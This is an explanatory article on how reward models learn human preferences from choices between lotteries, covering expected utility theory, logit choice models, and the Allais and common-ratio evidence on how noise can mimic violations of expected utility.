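# Learning human risk preferences from choices between lotteries

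## What does a reward model assume when it learns from choices between lotteries?

In reward learning, engineers infer what people want from the options they choose, instead of writing the goal down by hand. They show someone two options, record which one the person picks, and repeat this many times. They then fit a reward model, a function that scores outcomes, so that chosen options tend to score higher than rejected ones. They use these scores as the target when training or steering another system, such as a chatbot or a robot. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making language models behave as people wish.

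A patient choosing between an operation and tablets compares different chances of recovery, no change and harm. If the patient knows the chances, decision theorists call each option a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. Researchers who learn preferences from choices between lotteries usually assume expected utility (EU) theory. In this theory, a utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing, and a lottery is worth the probability-weighted sum of its outcomes' utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in the 1940s, and experimenters have been finding choices that contradict it since the 1950s.

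### Lotteries as points in a triangle

A lottery over a fixed list of n outcomes is a vector p = (p₁, …, pₙ) of probabilities that add up to one. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex.

With three outcomes, such as winning nothing, winning 3,000 and winning 4,000, the simplex is a triangle. The horizontal axis shows the probability of winning nothing, the vertical axis shows the probability of winning 4,000, and the remaining probability goes to 3,000. Winning 3,000 for certain is the corner where the axes meet, winning nothing for certain is the corner at the far right, and winning 4,000 for certain is the corner at the top. Points on the sloping edge between the last two corners are gambles that pay either 4,000 or nothing. Points inside the triangle give all three outcomes some chance. Moving up turns some chance of 3,000 into a chance of 4,000, and moving left turns some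 chance of nothing into a chance of 3,000, so anyone who prefers more money prefers lotteries further up and to the left.

Mixing two lotteries p and q gives a lottery on the straight line between them. If a coin lands heads with probability α, and the person plays p on heads and q on tails, the result is the lottery αp + (1 − α)q.

### The axioms and what they buy

The notation p ≿ q means that a person likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as follows.

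- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≿ q or q ≿ p. Both can hold, and then the person is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Independence: q ≿ r exactly when αp + (1 − α)q ≿ αp + (1 − α)r, for every p and every α from 0 up to but not including 1.
- Continuity: if p ≿ q ≿ r, there is some α at which αp + (1 − α)r is exactly as good as q.

The most important assumption is independence. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* with a person who prefers an apple to a banana and is offered two coins with the same bias. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. By independence, the person prefers the apple coin whatever the bias, because the chocolate is common to both. The axiom sounds hard to reject in this example, but Bowling and colleagues recall that it was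 the one that made early readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern sceptical.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility uᵢ for each outcome such that

p ≿ q exactly when Σ pᵢuᵢ ≥ Σ qᵢuᵢ.

The utilities are unique up to scale and origin. Replacing every u with au + b, for a positive a, preserves all the preferences, and no other change does. An analyst can therefore set two of the utilities freely, usually 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best.

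Representing preferences with a single score requires continuity. Without it, as Shakerinava and colleagues explain, a 1954 result by Hausner still gives utilities, but they are lists of numbers compared entry by entry, like words in a dictionary. Someone who would accept no chance of a disaster, however small the chance and however large the gain, has preferences of this kind. An engineer who fits one number per outcome assumes that the person being modelled does not have such preferences.

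In the triangle, EU has a very plain look. Set u(0) = 0, u(4,000) = 1 and u(3,000) = m. Let x be the probability of winning nothing and y the probability of winning 4,000. Expected utility is then

m(1 − x − y) + y = m − mx + (1 − m)y.

If this is constant, y rises with x along a line of slope m/(1 − m). The person finds all the lotteries on this line equally good, so it is called an indifference line. The slope is the same everywhere in the triangle, so the indifference lines are straight and parallel. Independence gives the same result without algebra. If the person is indifferent between p and q, then mixing both with q shows that every point on the line between them is just as good, so indifference lines are straight. Mixing both with a third lottery gives a shorter, parallel segment whose ends are also equally good, so the lines are parallel. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only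 about average winnings, m is 0.75 and the slope is 3. Steeper lines mean more aversion to risk, since the person wants a larger increase in the chance of 4,000 in return for the same increase in the chance of nothing.

This is a strong prediction because the same slope must hold for both near-certain prizes and long shots. The Allais and common-ratio choices are the best-known cases where people's answers do not fit it.

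### Why sure outcomes reveal an order and lotteries reveal more

A person choosing between 3,000 and 4,000, both for certain, takes the 4,000, and takes the 3,000 when the alternative is nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and 4,000 has utility 1, these choices fit any utility m between 0 and 1 for 3,000. However many sure outcomes the person ranks, any set of utilities in the same order explains the ranking, so the analyst learns only the order, which economists call ordinal utility.

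A lottery adds the missing information. Suppose the person is indifferent between 3,000 for sure and a gamble that pays 4,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The two options have equal expected utility, so

u(3,000) = p × u(4,000) + (1 − p) × u(0) = p.

The probability at which a person is indifferent measures the utility of the sure amount. If indifference comes at p = 0.85, then u(3,000) = 0.85, which means 3,000 lies 85% of the way from nothing to 4,000 on this person's utility scale. That is above the risk-neutral value of 0.75, so the person is risk-averse. In practice nobody reports the exact point of indifference, so each choice gives only a bound. If a person prefers the sure 3,000 to the gamble at p = 0.8, then u(3,000) is above 0.8. Further questions narrow the range.

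The same device works for any outcomes. Bowling and colleagues show how a preference alone can reveal the size of a difference in utility. If a person is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the step from B up to A is as large as the step from D up to C. Utility measured this way is cardinal, meaning that ratios of differences carry information. A machine needs cardinal utility if its actions have uncertain effects. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that an ordinal utility function generally fails to capture preferences over such actions.

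All of this holds only if people choose according to EU, under which the spacing of the utilities accounts for a person's whole attitude to risk. Someone might take the sure 3,000 because they treat a stated 80% chance as smaller than it is (probability weighting), and the calculation above would wrongly attribute that choice to how much they value 3,000.

### The standard learner

People also contradict themselves. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice again repeat their answer about 75 to 85% of the time. If a learner treated every answer as exact, soon no utilities would fit them all, so it needs a model of error.

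The standard one adds a random error to the expected utility of each option. The person picks p over q when

u·p + ε₁ ≥ u·q + ε₂,

where u·p is short for Σ pᵢuᵢ. Chen and Liu, like most of the literature, give the errors a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, whose spread is s. Write Δ for the difference u·(p − q). For a fixed value x of ε₁, the probability that ε₂ is small enough is exp(−e^(−(x + Δ)/s)). Averaging over x, with the substitution t = e^(−x/s), leaves the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−Δ/s))) over all positive t, and this equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/s)). With β = 1/s, and σ for the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the result is

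P(p chosen over q) = σ(β u·(p − q)).

This is the logit choice rule. It is usually called Bradley–Terry in machine learning and Boltzmann rationality in robotics. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option. As β grows, the probability that they choose the better option approaches 1.

To fit the rule, let zₖ be +1 if the person chose pₖ in question k and −1 if they chose qₖ. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answers:

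L(u, β) = −Σₖ log σ(β zₖ u·(pₖ − qₖ)).

This is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept. The inputs are the differences in probability between the two lotteries, and the coefficients are w = βu. The loss is convex in w, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

For example, if a person chooses 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000 in 62% of trials, and over a 50% chance of 4,000 in 97% of trials, the log-odds of these frequencies are about 0.5 and 3.5. With w(0) = 0, the rule gives w(3,000) − 0.8w(4,000) = 0.5 and w(3,000) − 0.5w(4,000) = 3.5, so w(4,000) = 10 and w(3,000) = 8.5. Setting u(4,000) = 1 gives β = 10 and u(3,000) = 0.85.

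The normalisation in the last step was a convention. The components of each difference pₖ − qₖ sum to zero, so adding a constant to all the utilities leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling u while halving β. Chen and Liu note that choices cannot separate the utilities from the size of the error, and they fix the ends of the scale at 0 and 1. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, does the same. Once the ends are fixed, the data determine the remaining utilities if the questions vary enough. With three outcomes, this requires two questions whose probability differences point in different directions, as in the example.

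This kind of identifiability guarantees recovery of the utilities only when data are unlimited. Helzner ran simulations in which the learner had to estimate both a person's utilities and their beliefs about unstated probabilities. Including choices with stated probabilities made the utilities identifiable in principle, but with the number of choices held equal, it narrowed the intervals around them by less than 1%. Chen and Liu supplement the data with prior assumptions by requiring the fitted utility to be increasing and concave (each extra unit of money adds less), with a bounded slope. The fitting problem remains convex under these constraints, but a concave utility under EU means risk aversion, so their method cannot detect that a person likes risk.

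The error model can also distort what the learner concludes about risk. Helzner cites a warning by the economists Apesteguia and Ballester that, with β held fixed, a more risk-averse person may not be predicted to choose the safe option more often. For example, 3,000 for sure and an even chance of 2,000 or 4,000 have the same expected utility for a risk-neutral person. For a moderately risk-averse person, the sure amount has the higher expected utility. But an extremely risk-averse person gives 2,000 and 3,000 almost the same utility as 4,000, so the difference shrinks again and the model predicts a nearly even chance of choosing either option, even though this person is the most risk-averse of the three.

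### Where lotteries enter reward learning

Most preference data for language models contain no lotteries. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. The rater can read both poems in full, so the choice is between sure outcomes. The usual loss, which Rawat (2026) sets out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, is the one above with the expected utilities replaced by the scores of two fixed texts.

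A language model generates text at random, so its output for a given prompt is a lottery over texts. In the next stage of training, engineers adjust the model to maximise the expected score of its text, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. This treats the score as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, even though no rater was asked about a gamble.

The spacing of the scores then matters a lot. Suppose three texts score 0, 1 and 3. A model that writes the worst text half the time and the best text the other half averages 1.5, which beats a model that always writes the middle text. If the scores were 0, 2 and 3, the order would be the same, but the model that always writes the middle text would win. How often raters pick each text decides between the two sets of scores. Under the logit rule, scores of 0, 1 and 3 mean that raters choose the middle text over the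 worst 73% of the time and the best over the middle 88% of the time. With scores of 0, 2 and 3, the two percentages swap.

So choices between sure outcomes can reveal more than an order of preference when the answers are noisy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that noiseless comparisons carry only ordinal information, while Boltzmann noise adds cardinal information. But to use the cardinal information, the learner has to assume that how often people waver between two texts measures the same thing as the risk they would run to get the better one, and the comparisons themselves cannot test that assumption. If people never waver, as with 3,000 against 4,000, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. When the labels come from many people, a 73% split may reflect disagreement between raters and be little evidence of how strongly any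 of them feels.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, treat comparisons between responses as ordinal and prove that no algorithm relying on them alone can systematically recover the model people would most prefer. Their example is a choice between fixing a factual error on one prompt and improving the style on another. A rater who compares responses to one prompt at a time never faces that trade-off. The comparisons also reveal only differences in score, so the reward's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the reward becomes unique only once the analyst knows its value for some reference action. The arbitrary zero points don't harm training, because adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt favours none of them. The relative size of differences across prompts does matter,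 and Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure it directly by collecting 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for a better response.

For robots and software agents that act in the world, the options people choose between can themselves be lotteries. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes a general scheme in which a grounding function maps a person's choice, such as a comparison or a correction, to a probability distribution over trajectories, the sequences of states and actions a robot might go through. The scheme assumes that the person chooses by the logit rule, applied to the expected reward of each distribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents the same construction. Expected utility is therefore part of the learner's model of the human, and choices that do not follow it will directly mislead the learner.

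However, researchers often simplify the distribution to a single trajectory. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a common set-up in which researchers show a person two sequences of states and apply the logit rule to their returns, the total reward along each. For example, a robot might carry a tray by a fast route, with a 5% chance of dropping it, or by a slow, safe one. If the rater watches recordings of both trips and the robot doesn't drop the tray in either, the fast trip looks better, and the 5% chance does not affect the answer. The rater would be choosing between lotteries if they instead judged the two plans with the chance of a drop written beside each.

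*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a person as judging an unfinished recording by its reward so far plus the value of the position it ends in. That value depends on what the person expects to happen next, so the recording is a gamble with odds that the person supplies and the learner does not observe.

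## Which human choices contradict expected utility, and how is noise ruled out?

Under expected utility, a person's indifference lines have the same slope everywhere in the triangle. Maurice Allais doubted that people choose this way, and in 1953 he published two pairs of choices as a counterexample. Experimenters have since put versions of them to more than 20,000 people, and many give answers that no utility function can fit. But people also contradict themselves when asked the same question twice, and economists still disagree about how much of the pattern is noise.

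### The Allais choices

In Allais's best-known example, a person makes two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, each paying nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice, because even a 1% chance of nothing seems a poor risk when a fortune is guaranteed. In the second, where both options will probably pay nothing, they choose the chance of 500 million because 10% and 11% seem much alike.

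Set u(0) = 0 and count in millions. Taking the certain 100 means

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500).

Taking the 10% chance of 500 million means 0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100). No utility function can satisfy both this inequality and the one implied by the other choice. The two questions differ only in what happens in 89% of cases, when the person gets 100 million in one question and nothing in the other, whichever option they choose. Under the independence axiom, this shared outcome should not affect their choice. Economists call its influence the common-consequence effect, or the Allais paradox.

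In *Prospect Theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) gave students and university staff versions of these choices with smaller, imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. The table shows some of their results. Any probability not listed is the chance of winning or losing nothing.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Share choosing the safer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for sure | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400 | 82% |
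| 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 17% |
| 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% |
| Lose 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 8% |
| 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 58% |

The top two rows are an Allais pair. The next two show the common-ratio effect, which also goes back to Allais. Dividing both winning probabilities by four turns a sure 3,000 into a 25% chance of 3,000, and an 80% chance of 4,000 into a 20% chance. Set u(0) = 0, u(4,000) = 1 and u(3,000) = m. Preferring the sure 3,000, as most people did, requires m > 0.8. Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000, as most people also did, requires 0.2 > 0.25m, so m < 0.8. No value of m satisfies both. The same people answered both questions, and 80% made the first choice and 65% the second, so at least 45% made both.

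In the triangle, the line from 3,000 for sure to the 80% gamble has a slope of 4. The line between the two long shots has the same slope and is a quarter as long. Someone who makes both majority choices has indifference lines steeper than 4 near the sure 3,000 and flatter than 4 near the corner where winning nothing is certain, so the lines fan out instead of running parallel. Choosing the safer option when it is certain and the riskier one when both are long shots is the Allais pattern. Both this pattern and the opposite pair of choices, called the reverse pattern, contradict expected utility.

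### Gains, losses and small stakes

In the last two rows of the table, the common-ratio prizes become losses, and the majority preferences reverse. Most people preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this the reflection effect.

On its own, the switch from risk aversion for gains to risk seeking for losses is consistent with expected utility, because a utility function can be concave for gains and convex for losses. The switch does rule out Chen and Liu's constraint that utility is concave everywhere. It is also hard to reconcile with the usual practice in economics of defining utility over final wealth. Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more, and 84% took the sure 500.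 They told another group to imagine receiving 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% took the gamble. In terms of final outcomes, both groups had the same choice between 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

The reflection effect may depend on the payoffs being hypothetical. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) cites an experiment by Laury and Holt in which the effect was no longer the most common pattern when participants played for real money.

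The economist Matthew Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, raised a different difficulty for utility over final wealth. Suppose someone with a concave utility function turns down an even bet to win 110 or lose 100, and would do so at any level of wealth. Let u′(w) be the utility of one more unit of money at wealth w. Because u′ falls as wealth rises, the 110 they might win adds at least 110u′(w + 110), and the 100 they might lose costs at most 100u′(w − 100). Turning the bet down therefore implies

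u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) u′(w − 100).

So every 210 of extra wealth cuts the value of additional money by at least an eleventh. However much the person wins, the gain therefore raises utility by at most 210u′(w) × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310u′(w). Every 210 lost makes money at least 10% more valuable, so losing 1,680 lowers utility by at least 2,401u′(w). The person must therefore refuse a 50–50 bet to lose 1,680 or win a billion. Rabin's tighter calculation shows that this holds even for a loss of 1,000.

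Refusing a coin flip that loses 100 or wins 110 seems ordinary. Rabin proved that if someone maximizes expected utility over wealth and would refuse this bet at every level of wealth, they would also refuse a coin flip that risks 1,000, however large the prize, which seems absurd. He concluded that the curvature of utility over wealth cannot explain caution about small bets. His proof does not apply if the person would accept the small bet at some levels of wealth, or if utility depends on gains and losses and drops more steeply for losses.

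### How well the effects replicate

In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put Kahneman and Tversky's forty-year-old questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little but the currency. The original results held for 94% of the items, though often with smaller effects.

That is strong evidence about those particular questions, but other versions can give very different results. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reports the following counts for both effects.

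| | Designs | Allais pattern more common | No clear difference | Reverse pattern more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-consequence effect | 81 | 38 | 27 | 16 |
| Common-ratio effect | 143 | 85 | 43 | 15 |

The Allais pattern is much more common with large imaginary prizes than with small real ones. Blavatskyy and colleagues list an experiment by Conlisk in which 44% of participants showed the pattern and 7% showed the reverse, with imaginary prizes of millions of dollars. In Conlisk's pilot with small real prizes, the figures were 4% and 6%. Huck and Müller found the pattern in 34% of a Dutch sample facing large imaginary prizes, but in only 7% of laboratory participants facing small real ones. Large prizes are almost always imaginary in this literature, so these comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of a prize's size from the effect of its being real.

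How the options are described also affects how often the Allais pattern appears. When Conlisk broke each gamble into three steps to make the options' shared part easier to see, the Allais pattern fell to 11% and the reverse pattern rose to 17%. Across the common-ratio experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that describing options as plain probabilities, instead of in stages, makes the Allais pattern about 21 percentage points more likely. The pattern also becomes more common when the winning probabilities are divided by a larger number or the middle prize is brought close to the top one. In the common-consequence experiments, the reverse pattern tends to appear when the riskier option moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst outcomes. Allais moved ten times as much to the best outcome as to the worst. In an experiment by Baillon and colleagues with a nearly equal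 split, 56% of participants showed the reverse pattern and 3% showed the Allais pattern.

Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the Allais paradox is fragile. This fairly describes the Allais pattern but offers little support for expected utility, because the reverse pattern is also a violation, and 54 of the 81 common-consequence designs produced a clear imbalance in one direction or the other. A design without an imbalance is not evidence that people follow expected utility either. If one option is much better than the other, nearly everyone chooses it in both questions, whatever theory describes them.

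*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) shows that common-ratio questions can reveal some violations of expected utility only within a narrow range of prizes and probabilities. In its simulation, a person who distorts probabilities, and therefore violates expected utility, faced 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. This person showed the Allais pattern in only 383 of them, about 10%. In all 383, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payoff.

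### Why noise can look like a violation

The standard learner's combination of expected utility and logit noise can produce a common-ratio effect by itself. Under the logit rule, the probability of choosing 3,000 for sure over the 80% gamble is σ(β(m − 0.8)). Dividing both winning probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the choice probability becomes σ(β(m − 0.8)/4). The noise stays the same size, so it more often leads to a choice of the option with lower expected utility.

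To match the 80% who took the sure 3,000, β(m − 0.8) must be about 1.39. The second choice divides both chances of winning by four, which reduces this value to 0.35, so the model predicts that 59% will prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 to the 20% chance of 4,000. An experimenter who saw 80% fall to 59% might conclude that people violate expected utility, although the people in this model have fixed utilities and make random mistakes.

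But Kahneman and Tversky found 35%, not 59%. For one person, or for a group with identical preferences, noise of this kind can pull the share towards 50% but never across it. In a mixed population the share can cross 50%, because some people may strongly prefer the gamble while others only slightly prefer the sure amount. But if 80% of a population of logit choosers take the sure 3,000, at least 56% must take the 25% chance of 3,000, however their utilities and noise levels vary. The minimum occurs when about 12% always gamble and the rest take the sure amount 91% of the time.

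Echenique and Tserenjigmid discuss a very permissive criterion, which assumes only that people choose the option they prefer at least half the time. Someone who prefers the safer option in both questions could then choose it every time in the first and half the time in the second. Someone who prefers the riskier option in both could choose the safer one half the time in the first and never in the second. In either case, the share choosing the safer option can fall by at most 50 percentage points. The common-ratio result, a drop of 45 points, is within this limit. The Allais pair in the table exceeds it, with a drop of 65 points, from 82% to 17%, although the prizes were imaginary and only 72 people answered.

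The permissive criterion also rarely detects real violations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments with people who distort probabilities, and the criterion rejected expected utility in only three. They prefer to test whether the majority's choice changes. This test rejected expected utility in 9,727 of the simulations, and they prove that it does not wrongly reject expected utility under several common models of noise. Applied to the 143 common-ratio designs, it finds the Allais pattern in 41% and the reverse in 7%. In a mixed population, though, a change in the majority's choice is weaker evidence than a change in one person's usual choice, for the reason given above.

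They also object to calling the standard model expected utility, because it adds a separate random error to each lottery's utility and so allows a person to choose a clearly worse option, such as a 50% chance of 10 over a 60% chance of 10. They favour random expected utility, in which a person's utilities vary from one choice to the next but the person always maximises expected utility exactly. Dividing the winning probabilities by four never changes which option has the higher expected utility, so this model predicts the same share of people to choose the safer option in both common-ratio questions, and any real drop in that share is evidence against it. This is a reasonable defence of the traditional reading of the experiments. It settles less for reward learning, where most learners assume the logit rule and the question is whether people depart from that rule.

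### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking people for amounts. Instead of choosing between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, a participant reports the sure amount x that is exactly as good as the gamble. The participant then reports the amount y for which a 25% chance of y is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility,

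u(x) = 0.8u(4,000) and 0.25u(y) = 0.2u(4,000),

so x = y. Someone with the Allais pattern likes certainty and will accept a smaller sure amount, so x is less than y. Noise makes both answers less precise, and usually y more than x, but if the errors are centred on zero, it need not push one above the other. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* explains that McGranaghan and colleagues also ran a version in which participants adjust the gamble's prize instead of the safer amount.

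In an online experiment with 900 participants, people's valuations showed no systematic common-ratio preference. The same people also made ordinary choices, and the results showed that noise could generate the common-ratio effect even in individuals whose valuations gave no sign of it. Some individuals did show the preference, and those whose valuations had the Allais pattern were more likely to show it in their choices too.

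Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute the method. When noise in utility is converted into money, the curvature of the utility function can shift the average answer. For instance, if utility is the square root of money, the reported amount is the square of a noisy quantity, so its average rises with the size of the noise. They prove that if the size of the noise can differ freely between the tasks, expected utility fits any pair of average valuations. Counting how often x exceeds y, instead of comparing averages, avoids this problem but can give the wrong answer if a person's errors in the two tasks are related.

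This makes a null result harder to interpret, but it does not explain McGranaghan and colleagues' null result. If the noise in utility is equally large in both tasks and the person is risk-averse, the bias raises the average of y above the average of x. That would look like a common-ratio preference, which they did not find. The choice of questions is a more plausible explanation. Earlier experimenters had mostly used sure amounts between 75% and 100% of the gamble's average payoff, where the Allais pattern is easiest to find, while McGranaghan and colleagues used a wider range. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their majority test to the choices in that experiment, they found the Allais pattern in 10% of the designs and the reverse in another 10%.

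People may also judge options differently when valuing them than when choosing between them. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, Schneider and Shor (2016) presented the same options in choice, pricing and happiness-rating tasks. The most common choices followed the Allais pattern, but the most common happiness ratings favoured the safer option in both questions.

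A follow-up paper, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), looked at both effects over a much wider range of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that the leading alternatives to expected utility do not fit. An earlier abstract, on a Caltech seminar page, reports small but significant common-ratio preferences and a systematic reversal of the common-consequence effect. So expected utility fails in these data too, but often in the opposite direction from the one Allais described.

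### Testing every utility function at once

Each proof so far used one pair of questions. A real dataset may contain hundreds of questions, and a violation may appear only when several answers are combined. Lim and Strzalecki (2026) point out in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that checking the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms one at a time can miss such a violation. For example, a program that looked for direct violations of independence would find none in the Allais choices, because the axiom links each Allais question to a simpler one without the shared 89%, and nobody asked the participants that simpler question.

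A condition that Peter Fishburn published in 1975 solves the problem. For each question i, let dᵢ be the chosen lottery minus the rejected one, as a vector of differences in probability. A utility function u fits the answers if u·dᵢ > 0 for every i. Fishburn's condition is that such a u exists exactly when no set of non-negative weights λᵢ, adding up to one, gives

Σ λᵢdᵢ = 0.

The proof has two parts. First, if every u·dᵢ is positive, any weighted average of the u·dᵢ is also positive, so Σ λᵢdᵢ cannot be zero. Second, if no weighted average of the dᵢ is zero, then by a standard result in geometry a flat surface separates zero from the set of these averages, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the utilities.

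For the common-ratio majorities, with the outcomes in the order 0, 3,000 and 4,000, the differences are

d₁ = (0, 1, 0) − (0.2, 0, 0.8) = (−0.2, 1, −0.8)

d₂ = (0.8, 0, 0.2) − (0.75, 0.25, 0) = (0.05, −0.25, 0.2).

Since d₁ + 4d₂ = 0, weights of 1/5 and 4/5 prove that no utility function fits. Suppose a random draw picks the question with the sure 3,000 with probability 1/5 and the question with the long shots with probability 4/5. Someone who always receives the option they chose has a 64% chance of nothing, a 20% chance of 3,000 and a 16% chance of 4,000. Someone who always receives the option they rejected has exactly the same chances. The chosen and rejected options therefore combine into identical lotteries, even though the person prefers the chosen option in each question.

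With more questions, a computer can search for the utilities by solving a linear program. It maximises a number t, subject to u·dᵢ ≥ t for every question and to each utility lying between 0 and 1. Setting all the utilities equal always achieves t = 0. If the maximum is above zero, some utilities fit every answer, and if it is exactly zero, none do. Standard software solves this quickly even for large datasets, whereas checking an equivalent axiom in every arrangement of n questions would take 2ⁿ × n! checks, or about 3.7 billion for ten questions. The analyst can add constraints so that larger amounts of money have higher utilities. The test depends on well-chosen questions. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if experimenters draw the prizes at random from a continuous range, some utility function will fit whatever people answer.

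### A pair of questions that noise cannot explain

The linear program treats every answer as exact, so a single slip can make it reject expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki therefore extend the approach to the share of people, or of repeated answers, that favours each option. Their strong linearity axiom applies to two questions, p₁ against q₁ and p₂ against q₂. It requires that

if p₂ − q₂ = λ(p₁ − q₁) for some λ > 0, the same share chooses p₁ over q₁ as chooses p₂ over q₂.

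Random expected utility assumes that each person follows expected utility exactly, but that utility functions differ between people. Multiplying the chances of winning in both options by the same positive number λ multiplies each person's utility difference by λ, which does not change its sign, so the share choosing the gamble must stay the same. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio questions, 20% chose the gamble when the alternative was a sure 3,000, and 65% chose it when the chances of winning in both options were cut to a quarter. Differences between people therefore cannot explain the result without noise as well.

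For three questions, if p₃ − q₃ is a sum of positive multiples of the other two differences, the shares s₁, s₂ and s₃ choosing p₁, p₂ and p₃ must also satisfy

s₁ + s₂ − 1 ≤ s₃ ≤ s₁ + s₂.

Under expected utility, anyone who prefers both p₁ and p₂ must also prefer p₃, and anyone who prefers neither cannot prefer p₃. Lim and Strzalecki show that conditions of this type are enough for up to four questions. With more questions, an analyst has to check whether the observed shares are an average of the answer patterns that individual utility functions allow.

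Noise of constant size breaks strong linearity when λ is not 1, as the common-ratio calculation showed. When λ is 1, the utility differences in the two questions are equal, and noise affects both in the same way. Lim and Strzalecki use this to redesign the common-ratio questions. With prizes of 0, 3 and 4, their first question offers 3 for sure, or a gamble with a 5% chance of 0, a 75% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4. Their second offers a 25% chance of 3, or a 20% chance of 4, with 0 otherwise. Subtracting the safer option from the riskier one in each gives

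(0.05, 0.75, 0.20) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.05, −0.25, 0.20)

(0.80, 0, 0.20) − (0.75, 0.25, 0) = (0.05, −0.25, 0.20).

In both questions, the expected utility of the riskier option minus that of the safer one is 0.05u(0) − 0.25u(3) + 0.20u(4), whatever the utilities. Expected utility with independent noise from the same distribution therefore predicts that the same share of people will choose the riskier option in each. Random expected utility predicts the same, so if the shares really differ, both explanations fail. In the original common-ratio questions, the utility difference is four times as large in the question with the sure amount, so noise alone can make the shares differ. Lim and Strzalecki calculate that common models without the independence axiom predict unequal shares at typical parameter values. Equal shares would not prove that people follow expected utility, since other models can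 happen to predict them for a particular pair of questions.

They do not report running these questions on people. However, the two questions have the same structure as Allais's common-consequence example, because they differ only in whether a shared 75% chance gives 3 or nothing. All the common-consequence designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues analyse have equal probability differences, so existing experiments already provide evidence about the prediction.

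Some experiments use the same probabilities as Lim and Strzalecki, but with a middle prize worth about 70% of the top one instead of 75%. In a 1991 experiment by Starmer and Sugden with small real prizes, 35.6% of 160 participants showed the Allais pattern and 8.8% showed the reverse, according to figures collected by Blavatskyy and colleagues. So the share choosing the safer option fell by about 27 percentage points between the questions. Expected utility with equal noise predicts no change. List and Haigh found a drop of 33 points among 30 students, but a rise of about 4 points among 54 professional traders.

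These results count against the standard learner's model, at least for the students, but they do not exclude every kind of noise. People may make fewer mistakes when one option is a sure amount, because it is easier to judge. If most of them prefer the safer option, more of them would then choose it in the question with the sure amount, even if everyone followed expected utility. An experimenter could check by asking each person both questions many times. If someone chooses the safer option more than half the time in one question and less than half the time in the other, a difference in the amount of noise cannot explain this.

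## How do rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory value a lottery?

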